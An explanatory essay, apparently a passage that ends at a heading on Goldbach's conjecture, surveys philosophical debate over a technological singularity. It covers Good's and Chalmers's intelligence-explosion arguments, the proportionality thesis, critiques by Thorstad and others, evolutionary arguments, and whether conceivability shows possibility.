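# How theorists argue about a technological singularity and future machine intelligence

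## What the singularity claim says and how it is argued

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines that can design better machines set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence, far past the human level. Nobody has observed such an event, so people who argue about it rely on chains of premises, imagined machines, theorems about computation, growth equations, and measurements of quantities that may or may not track machine intelligence. A few terms recur in the debate. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level across most cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, repeated over generations. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems builds a more capable one.

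The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. A machine that outdoes every chemist at chemistry but negotiates worse than a competent diplomat does not meet this very demanding definition, though it might still be good enough at designing machines to start an intelligence explosion.

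Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes that condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but in *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers ends his quotation just before it.

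### The word and its senses

The word "singularity" has a separate history. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article on his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This single sentence in a long memoir does not mention intelligent machines, and it does not make clear whether the word was von Neumann's or Ulam's own. Later writers are more definite. Vinge says that von Neumann used the term, and the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, says that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival.

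Vinge saw that the old remark was about ordinary technical progress. For him, the creation of superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He described four ways such intelligence could arise: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the word "singularity" because he thought existing models of the future would have to be discarded at that point. This is a claim about the limits of prediction and does not by itself imply a particular rate of growth.

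By then a single word covered fast change, runaway intelligence and the failure of forecasts. Chalmers separated the uses into three:

- In the loose sense, a singularity is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. Ulam's sentence fits this use.
- In the moderate sense, it is an intelligence explosion driven by the mechanism Good described, at whatever speed and with or without any approach to infinity.
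- In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.

Chalmers takes the moderate sense as the core one. His later reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, makes the end point explicit by describing a rapid increase in intelligence up to superintelligence. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns this claim, and "singularity" without a qualifier is best kept for it. The strict sense, called a finite-time singularity, is the point at which a quantity in a model grows past every finite level before a fixed date. Evidence that technology is changing quickly and unpredictably supports the loose claim but may not support the moderate one.

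### Faster machines and cleverer machines

A speed explosion is a runaway increase in how fast machines think. Chalmers traces the argument for it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quotes a short version that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are human-level machines. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. An endless series of doublings would therefore fit within 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

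An intelligence explosion is a runaway increase in how well machines think, and a speed explosion is a runaway increase in how fast they think. Chalmers treats the two as logically independent. In a simple example, the first generation of machines takes two years to produce a successor, and each successor is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than its predecessor. After ten generations, just under four years have passed, and the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start. The infinitely many generations that remain take another day and a half in total. Without the speed-up, the same 2.6-fold gain takes twenty years, and intelligence grows at just under 5% a year and never becomes infinite. Without the gain in intelligence, the machines still think at a human level but run faster and faster.

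Vinge called fast thinking at the human level "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind. A dog's mind run at very high speed, he suggested, might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. He thought weak superhumanity could still be dangerous, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has years to work out advice that happens to set the prisoner free. Solomonoff also considered another kind of runaway, a growing population of artificial researchers, which does not require individual researchers to become faster or cleverer.

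Chalmers grants that speed and intelligence can't increase without end. Relativity and quantum mechanics rule it out, and so would a finite supply of energy in a classical universe. He claims only that speed and intelligence might approach the physical limits, and that human brains are probably nowhere near them. This is enough for a singularity in the moderate sense, but not in the strict sense.

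### Quantity, growth and discontinuity

In their introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against the idea of a technological singularity, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation before the middle of this century. They note that the word covers two very different scenarios, one with superintelligent software and one with enhanced human beings. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes from them a general form for singularity hypotheses, in which a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and this growth will bring about a discontinuity in human history.

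Theorists disagree about which quantity is supposed to grow. Good chose intelligence. According to Eden, others have used computations per second per dollar, economic growth, total output of goods and services, or the rate at which energy flows through a system of a given mass. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is supposed to grow through recursive self-improvement. The choice matters because growth in one quantity is evidence of growth in another only if someone has shown that the two move together. The falling price of computation is easy to measure, but a machine with ten times the computation need not be ten times as intelligent, or even clearly more intelligent.

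"Accelerating" also needs a definition. Growth can be measured in absolute terms, by the amount added, so that going from 1 to 2 equals going from 2 to 3, or in relative terms, by the percentage added, so that going from 1 to 2 equals going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth adds more each year at a constant percentage rate, so it accelerates only in absolute terms. Thorstad adds that exponential growth is often too slow for the event that defenders of the singularity claim describe. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and it would take twenty years even if it doubled every two. Most defenders have therefore assumed faster growth.

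The singularity hypothesis also requires rapid growth to continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. Periods of rapid growth are common, but they can end. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern held. Thorstad points out that forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

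As for the discontinuity, Chalmers sets the target for superintelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad describes the result as a world in which human destiny depends on artificial agents, which might upload people into digital form if things go well, or make humanity extinct or irrelevant if they go badly. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the growth but denies the discontinuity. Chaisson expects acceleration and superintelligence, but sees no reason to think the step more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier rises in complexity. Eden later listed superintelligence as a separate component, explaining that the 2012 definition had only implied it.

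### Is the concept too obscure to argue about?

Critics have long complained that "singularity" has no precise, agreed definition. Eden, who thinks the concept can be rescued, says accounts have differed over the singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, over whether it is an event or a period, and over whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, notes that people have used the term inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers now seldom use it.

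A sharper version of the complaint is a trilemma. If "singularity" has its literal mathematical meaning, it refers to something like the behaviour of 1/x at zero, which occurs in equations but probably never in nature. If it is a metaphor for a vast technological upheaval, its defenders rely on curves of accelerating progress, but the same data fit an S-shaped curve that levels off, so the evidence does not favour their reading. If it has neither kind of meaning, the claims that contain it are empty. According to this argument, researchers would do better to drop the concept in all three cases.

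The trilemma works best against writers who switch between the senses, using the literal one to make the claim dramatic and the metaphorical one to make it plausible. It is weaker against the moderate sense, in which machine intelligence will rise very far above the human level within decades because machines will design their successors. That claim is neither a metaphor nor about infinity. The point about S-shaped curves is a fair objection to extrapolating trends, but it challenges the evidence for the claim rather than its meaning, and Good's reasoning does not start from a trend curve.

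A doubt about "intelligence" remains, and it seems the right objection to pursue. The moderate claim is definite only if there is some way to compare the intelligence of very different systems. Chalmers admits that he assumes such a measure to get the argument started. Thorstad also grants the concept for the sake of argument, but asks for clarification when someone claims that artificial intelligence has grown by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years.

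### Five kinds of possibility

Much of the debate turns on whether a machine of some sort is "possible", and the word has at least five meanings.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A machine that prints the largest prime number is impossible even in this sense, because there is no largest prime. A computer cooled by hydrogen-free water is logically possible, because formal logic doesn't determine what water is made of.

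Metaphysical possibility is stricter. Something is metaphysically possible only if the world could have been that way. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, and if they are right, the hydrogen-free cooling system is metaphysically impossible. But on the common view that the laws of nature could have been different, a computer that sends signals faster than light is metaphysically possible.

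Something is physically possible only if the actual laws of nature allow it. The faster-than-light computer and Chalmers's endless series of doublings both fail this test. A detailed working emulation of a human brain is more likely to pass, since Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine made of law-governed parts.

Practical possibility is stricter still, because it requires that someone could achieve the thing with available means. Emulating a human brain is not practically possible now, because nobody can scan a living one in enough detail and run the result. Running an existing program on twice as many processors usually is practically possible.

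Epistemic possibility differs because it depends on what people know. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. For example, nobody has found a program that quickly factors any large number on an ordinary computer, and nobody has proved that none exists, so such a program is epistemically possible. If someone later proves that none exists, it will turn out to have been logically impossible all along.

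Practical possibility implies physical possibility, which implies metaphysical possibility, which implies logical possibility. The examples show that none of these implications holds in reverse. Epistemic possibility guarantees none of the other kinds. We therefore can't conclude that engineers could build such a machine just because we can describe it or because nobody has shown that it cannot exist.

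People also may not do everything they could do. Chalmers allows for this with what he calls defeaters: disasters, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention, any of which could stop a capacity from being exercised. Showing that something is possible also doesn't show how probable it is. A cheap device that outputs random bits could produce a working chess program a million bits long without breaking any law of nature, but the chance of getting that exact program in a million random bits is one in 2 to the power of a million.

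Thorstad applies the point to the singularity. He finds the growth that the hypothesis requires initially implausible, so he thinks its defenders need strong positive reasons to believe it will happen. In his view, they must do more than show that such growth is physically possible or that the evidence does not rule it out. A reader who finds the growth less surprising will ask for less evidence, but will still need some. The main kinds of argument can supply different parts of that evidence.

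| Kind of argument | What it works from | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Stated assumptions and the conclusion that follows from them | Which assumption must a critic deny, and at what cost? |
| Imagined cases | A description of a machine or a scenario | Does a general claim about machines fail in some case we can describe? |
| Formal limits | Theorems about computation | What can no program do, however clever its designer? |
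| Growth equations | A rule that links present capability to further gains | If the rule holds, does growth level off, continue steadily or run away? |
| Measurements | Trends, research records and surveys | Do the assumed rates fit what has happened so far? |

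## Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

Good's case for an intelligence explosion takes up only three sentences of his 1965 paper, and he left some of the reasoning for the reader to supply. Written out, the inference has six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. (This is Good's definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
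3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine can likewise design one better than itself, by a margin that does not dwindle away. (This step needs a premise that Good did not state.)
6. So machine intelligence climbs until it leaves human intelligence far behind.

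Steps 3 and 4 are sound enough. If humans designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design, and by definition it can design a better one than that. Step 5 needs a further assumption. The definition compares machines with humans, not with one another, so we can't infer from it whether the second machine is a better designer than the first, or by how much. We have to assume that more intelligence always brings enough extra design ability for the machines to keep improving. For an explosion rather than slow improvement, the generations must also follow one another quickly, and people or machines must build each one.

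Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959. Good (1962) gave a more concrete version. He imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more they reach "the baby Newton". They then educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that science would then develop explosively. By 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

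### From AI to AI++

Chalmers wanted a version of the argument that would force critics to say which premise they deny, so that everyone could see what the denial costs. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. Lightly reworded, his argument is:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
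2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls the three premises the equivalence premise (AI will match us), the extension premise (AI will lead to AI+) and the amplification premise (AI+ will lead to AI++).

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of these, so it also means within centuries, with perhaps one century added. Chalmers chose the long periods to be cautious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He also thought software was the main bottleneck, so he did not rely on trends in computer hardware. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out that on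 these time scales, AI++ may be likely, but nobody now alive will see it unless medicine greatly extends human life.

In Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters", a defeater is only something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. He deliberately avoided defining it more broadly, as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained that it was trivial in this way, since it amounted to saying that a claim is true unless something shows it to be false. The published definition answers most of this complaint. For example, if no system could be much more intelligent than a human, that would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater. The distinction is sometimes unclear,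 and Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count as either.

### Emulating a brain

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One concerns brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it there will be AI.

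Chalmers uses "machine" to mean only a system of law-governed parts, and the brain seems to be one, like every other organ of the body. He bases the claim that we can come to emulate the brain on the idea that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as we like, and on the general progress of science. The last step is nearly true by definition, because an emulation behaves roughly as a human does and Chalmers stipulates that behaviour is the measure of intelligence for this argument.

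This stipulation lets Chalmers set aside the objections of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who hold that a system could behave as we do and still have no mind. A system that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Other critics, including the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, deny that the brain works like an ordinary computer program. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require AI to be such a program. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could try to build those processes into an artificial system. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and cannot be reproduced. He finds little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

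It is easier to argue that emulation is possible in principle than that it will happen by a given date. In his 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers roughly estimated that it would take until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections very well, another century for the remaining structure that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates, not science. The long time scale makes the argument easier to defend, because a critic who objects that emulation is extremely hard must think it will remain out of reach for some three hundred years.

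### What evolution can tell us

Chalmers's other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without foresight or miracles, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The reasoning is that a problem solved by a blind process cannot be extremely hard. The argument does not require engineers to copy evolution.

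Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, showed that this does not follow. They compare the hypothesis that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the hypothesis that it evolves on only one such planet in 10 to the power of 1,000. On both hypotheses, every civilisation that asks the question will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where evolution failed have nobody to ask it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only certain situations contain observers. We therefore can't infer from the bare fact that we evolved whether intelligence is easy or almost impossibly hard to evolve. We can infer that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but the equivalence premise also requires the problem to be manageable.

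How much this weakens the evolutionary argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the easy one would become 10 to the power of 1,000 times as probable as the hard one. The evolutionary argument would then survive, but Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no data. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some chosen class. If every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, our existence favours neither hypothesis, and we have to look for other evidence.

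Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the observers' own line, so its repeated evolution in other lines suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extraordinarily hard. This evidence doesn't show how hard it was for nervous systems to evolve in the first place, since the common ancestor already had one, or how hard it is to get from a crow's abilities to a human's, which no other line has done.

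The timing of evolution is a second clue. Our history may have included several steps so improbable that each would normally take longer than the Earth remains habitable. Mathematical models imply that on planets where all such steps happen anyway, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, with a similar gap at the end. Earth has roughly a billion years left, so there is room for only a handful of hard steps, and probably for no more than one in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom also report the opposing argument that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet.

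Another way to use evolution is to rerun something like it on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the relevant nervous systems over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Computing power was then growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would multiply it by about 10^15, barely enough to reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

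Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. Chalmers has some sympathy with the self-indication assumption and agrees that the octopus is real evidence. But in 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested the case for human-level AI mainly on emulation.

### Methods that engineers can extend

The argument for the extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent systems. If such a method produces AI, then improving it will soon produce AI+. This follows from the definition, so the substantive claim is that AI will come from an extendible method.

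Not every method of creating human-level intelligence can be improved to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction routinely creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming look more promising. Engineers usually find ways to improve a learning algorithm or extend the training, and almost every program has had room for improvement.

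The two premises fit together awkwardly because, after 2012, the case for human-level AI depends mostly on emulation, which is the least extendible of the methods. Chalmers had seen this difficulty. Emulated brains on fast hardware could do research more quickly than we can, engineers could modify them, and studying them might teach us how thinking works. Each of these could lead to an extendible method, but each involves more than emulation alone, so a reader who accepts the emulation argument still has to assess whether any of them would succeed. Chalmers also acknowledges the possibility, which he thinks unlikely, that human intelligence is at a peak with no easy path upward. He adds that people might get past the human level by enhancing their own brains through genetics, drugs or implants, but he expects biology to limit this.

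### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by induction to get from AI+ to AI++. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system (AI₂, AI₃ and so on) is by definition created by the one before it and exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series can create the next, and does so, the series eventually reaches superintelligence.

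The argument depends mainly on the claim that every system can produce the next, more intelligent one. Chalmers supports this claim with a premise that Good left unstated, the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

The outcome depends heavily on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker. After 25 generations, the machines are 1.1²⁵, or about 10.8, times as intelligent as at the start. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a different pattern, in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is then 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never exceeds about 1.21, and almost three-quarters of that rise comes in the first two generations. In a third pattern, the gains shrink more slowly, to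 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on after the initial 10%, so that the tenth generation gains a tenth as much as the first.

| Generations | Steady 10% gain | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

In the third pattern, intelligence has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to rise tenfold. In all three patterns, the first gain is 10% and every machine builds a better one than itself. Only the steady gain produces an intelligence explosion within a realistic number of generations. The result therefore depends on the premise about returns, and watching the first one or two generations would barely help us tell the patterns apart.

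The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that if gains in intelligence shrink exponentially, their total approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, since each system must exceed its creator by at least δ. This is correct, but it leaves open whether machines that meet the definitions will ever exist, and Chalmers accepts that a critic can ask this.

Chalmers has some positive reasons for expecting that they will. Small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. He contrasts Turing, who gave us the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. He suggests that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities might well lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation by more than 10%. The Turing comparison is suggestive, but a comparison of two designers at one moment is little evidence about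 the long series that the proportionality thesis concerns, in which each designer has to improve on a harder starting point than the last. Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers's argument does not sufficiently support its assumptions about growth.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for a single kind of system over a limited number of generations. If superintelligence required a hundredfold increase, for example, gains of 10% per generation would reach it in 49 generations. As a fallback, he argues that speed and numbers could make up for some of the missing intelligence. In 2012 he imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its ideas were no better than theirs, he thought, it would be many levels beyond us.

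A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley offered a parody. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone will believe its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that it fails because we may not be able to produce a superteacher at all, and because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, particularly as human brains approach their limits. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that machine design is different, but has to give reasons based on how much a better designer improves the machines it designs.

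### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

Percentages of intelligence make sense only if there is a scale. Chalmers concedes that even if the argument works on one scale, rescaling, perhaps by taking logarithms, can almost certainly make it fail. He therefore limits the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with our intuitive judgements, so that reaching the top of the scale would count as superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

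Pigliucci complained more bluntly that Chalmers refused in his talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that when pressed he retreated to an unspecified quantity called G, linked in an unspecified way to unspecified abilities. He also accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Richard Brown, a philosopher who was at the same event, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument does not depend on extrapolation, since it starts from evolution and extendible methods. That seems right about the argument as published. The complaint about definitions is harder to dismiss, because although the paper defines the three terms, it does so by comparison with humans on a measure that it leaves open.

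The quantity G is Chalmers's attempt to manage without such a measure. Instead of general intelligence, he uses two specific capacities:

- G is a self-amplifying capacity. Systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming ability is a candidate.
- H is a capacity we care about, such as some kind of reasoning, that rises with G. The link can be loose: any level of H must be within reach if G rises far enough.

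Suppose we can create a system with δ times as much G as we have, where δ is greater than 1. Because design capacity rises at least in proportion to G, this system can create a second with at least δ times its own G, the second can create a third, and so on. G eventually passes any level we name, and so does H. The argument doesn't require a definition of intelligence, or even the assumption that intelligence is a single thing.

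Chalmers's version answers those who think that there are many cognitive abilities and no general one. Ned Block raised a related worry in a seminar that Brown describes, suggesting that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that will not explode. On Chalmers's version, one trick can be enough if improving it leads to further improvements in it and in other abilities. Whether other abilities would improve has to be asked for each one, and he thinks the link is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Sometimes an indirect link is enough, since better designers may be no happier themselves but may be better able to create happy systems.

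The new version doesn't require a measure of general intelligence, but it still relies on the proportionality thesis, which is now part of the definition of a self-amplifying capacity. Someone who doubted that gains in intelligence would keep up can raise the same doubt about gains in programming ability.

### The obstacles

The analysis also yields a list of ways in which a singularity might fail to happen. Chalmers sorts them into three groups:

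- Structural obstacles mean that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. We might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything more intelligent than ourselves, or able to do so only with diminishing returns.
- Correlation obstacles mean that some capacity does amplify itself, but the abilities we care about do not rise with it. Programs might become superb at writing programs without becoming any better at science or at making peace.
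- Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which Chalmers divides into situational ones, such as wars and shortages of energy, and motivational ones, such as reluctance or a ban.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. He is less worried about an upper limit on intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit it. He is also not very worried that designers will get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse, because an intelligent designer can see a promising design some distance away and jump to it.

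In 2010 Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely reason a singularity would not occur. People might decide against building AI+, or the AI+ systems might decline to create successors, either because we designed them that way or because they saw that successors would not serve their interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating still more intelligent machines might do so anyway, but earlier AI+ systems might be able to stop it. As Prinz observed, the probability of AI++ therefore depends on the probability of defeaters, which the argument leaves open. In the seminar that Brown describes, Prinz said he thought human extinction more likely than a singularity, a view that is consistent with accepting every premise of the argument.

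### The reply to 26 commentaries

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 contributions to a symposium on the paper, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012. By his count, about four fully supported the singularity claim, eleven or so leaned towards it or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it. Only three of those seven discussed his arguments in detail. The other four raised general doubts, for example that AI would lack a body, a culture or real understanding. Chalmers answered that engineers can give machines bodies and cultures if intelligence depends on them, and that his argument still works if "intelligence" means understanding.

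Two of the milder sceptics of the conclusion were the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the economist Robin Hanson. Dennett said that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be distorted by a human point of view. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would matter. Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is already rising and would reach the predicted level anyway. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough to reach AI+ levels but would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

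Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought that his arguments, and the prospects for a full-blown singularity, might depend largely on that thesis and on how intelligence is distributed among possible systems. In 2010 he had already called the thesis the most crucial assumption in the step from AI+ to AI++, although he judged that motives were the most likely obstacle to a singularity. The two views are compatible, since motives affect whether anyone starts or continues the process, while the returns on added intelligence affect how far it can go.

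### Which premises are empirical

Several premises are empirical. Observation could count against the claims that the brain works mechanically, that evolution needed no extraordinary luck, and that the first AI will come from a method engineers can extend. The clause about defeaters is also empirical. Analyzing intelligence cannot settle whether people or machines will want to build successors, or whether a war will stop them, because the answers depend on motives and events.

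Other premises concern what is possible. By saying that we will have the capacity to emulate a brain, Chalmers means that emulation will become practically possible within centuries. His point that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as we like supports only the claim that emulation is physically possible. To argue that it will also become practically possible, he relies on the record of scientific progress, which is empirical evidence, but not about emulating a human brain in particular.

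The proportionality thesis is partly a claim about possibility, since it concerns what machines at various levels of intelligence could design. It is also partly empirical, because definitions alone can't settle whether gains in intelligence would keep producing proportionate gains in design ability. Evidence about it is harder to find than evidence about human-level AI. The human brain proves that human-level intelligence can exist, but no known system proves that AI++ can, and in 2012 Chalmers said that he had no knockdown argument that it is possible. He relied instead on the vast number of possible computations and on how surprising it would be if evolution had come close to the best of them.

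## Whether conceivability shows possibility

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether something is possible just because we can describe it without finding a contradiction. Their usual examples are golden mountains, purple cows and prime numbers. The same question arises for machine intelligence, because it is easy to describe a machine far more intelligent than any person, find no contradiction, and conclude that such a machine is possible.

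The best-known statement of the principle that conceivability shows possibility is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume called it an established maxim that whatever we clearly conceive might exist, or that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He concluded that a golden mountain could exist because we can imagine one, and he counted a mountain without a valley as impossible because nobody can imagine it.

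Steffensen (2015), in *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, sets out the reasoning as a short argument:

1. Someone conceives of something, such as a blue swan.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. So a blue swan is possible.

The possibility here is metaphysical, meaning that the world could have been that way, whatever the actual laws of nature allow. Critics who raise what Steffensen calls the standard objection reject premise 2, with examples of things that are conceivable but impossible. Critics who raise his "uselessness" objection challenge premise 1, arguing that we can't establish that we have really conceived of what we claim to, so the maxim is no help even if it is true. One of Steffensen's examples is open to this objection. A man pictures his sister dunking a swan in blue paint and concludes that blue swans are possible. He has some reason to think that someone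 could paint a swan blue, but he hasn't considered whether a swan could grow blue feathers.

Philosophers put up with these difficulties because observation can't settle every question about what is possible. As Steffensen points out, we can see that an apple is green and infer that a green apple is possible, but we can't tell by looking whether the same apple could have been some other colour.

### What counts as conceiving

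Hume's maxim would fail if understanding a phrase were enough for conceiving, since everyone understands "a round square". In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a stricter test. A claim is conceivable for me if I can imagine a world that I take to verify it, roughly one where I can see that the claim is true. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of this test and quotes Yablo's requirement that the world be complete in space, time and contents.

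Nobody can imagine that much detail. Yablo answers that we can imagine a tiger as having a definite number of stripes without imagining any particular number, and we can treat many other details the same way. On his view, a person who passes the test has some justification for believing that the thing is possible, but may still be wrong.

Chalmers, whose argument for a singularity came later, distinguished negative from positive conceivability in 2002 and used the distinction again in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. A statement is negatively conceivable if we cannot rule it out by a priori reasoning, which doesn't depend on observation. It is positively conceivable if we can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. For example, we can positively conceive of a flying pig by imagining one flapping over a farmyard, but if we look at a long, unproved equation and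 find nothing wrong with it, we have only failed to rule it out.

Chalmers also distinguishes prima facie from ideal conceivability. A statement is prima facie conceivable for a person if it passes the relevant test after some thought, and ideally conceivable if no better reasoning could change that result. He thinks the flying pig is almost certainly conceivable in both senses.

He discusses a puzzle, which goes back to José Benardete, about a situation that seems conceivable only at first. You are alive just before noon, and only a grim reaper can kill you. One reaper will do so at 1 p.m. if you are still alive then, another at 12:30, another at 12:15, and so on without end. Each reaper seems easy to imagine, and so does the whole group. But the description contradicts itself. You can't be alive at any moment after noon, because some reaper would already have killed you, and no reaper can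 have killed you, because an earlier one would have done so first.

Chalmers holds that ideal conceivability entails possibility, if we are careful about how our words apply to the situation we imagine. He regards prima facie conceivability as a fallible guide, and a better one when it is positive. Requiring ideal conceivability makes the maxim safer but harder to use, because nobody is an ideal reasoner and even experts can miss a contradiction for years. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted a principle about sets after long reflection, and Bertrand Russell then derived a contradiction from it.

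### Goldbach's conjecture

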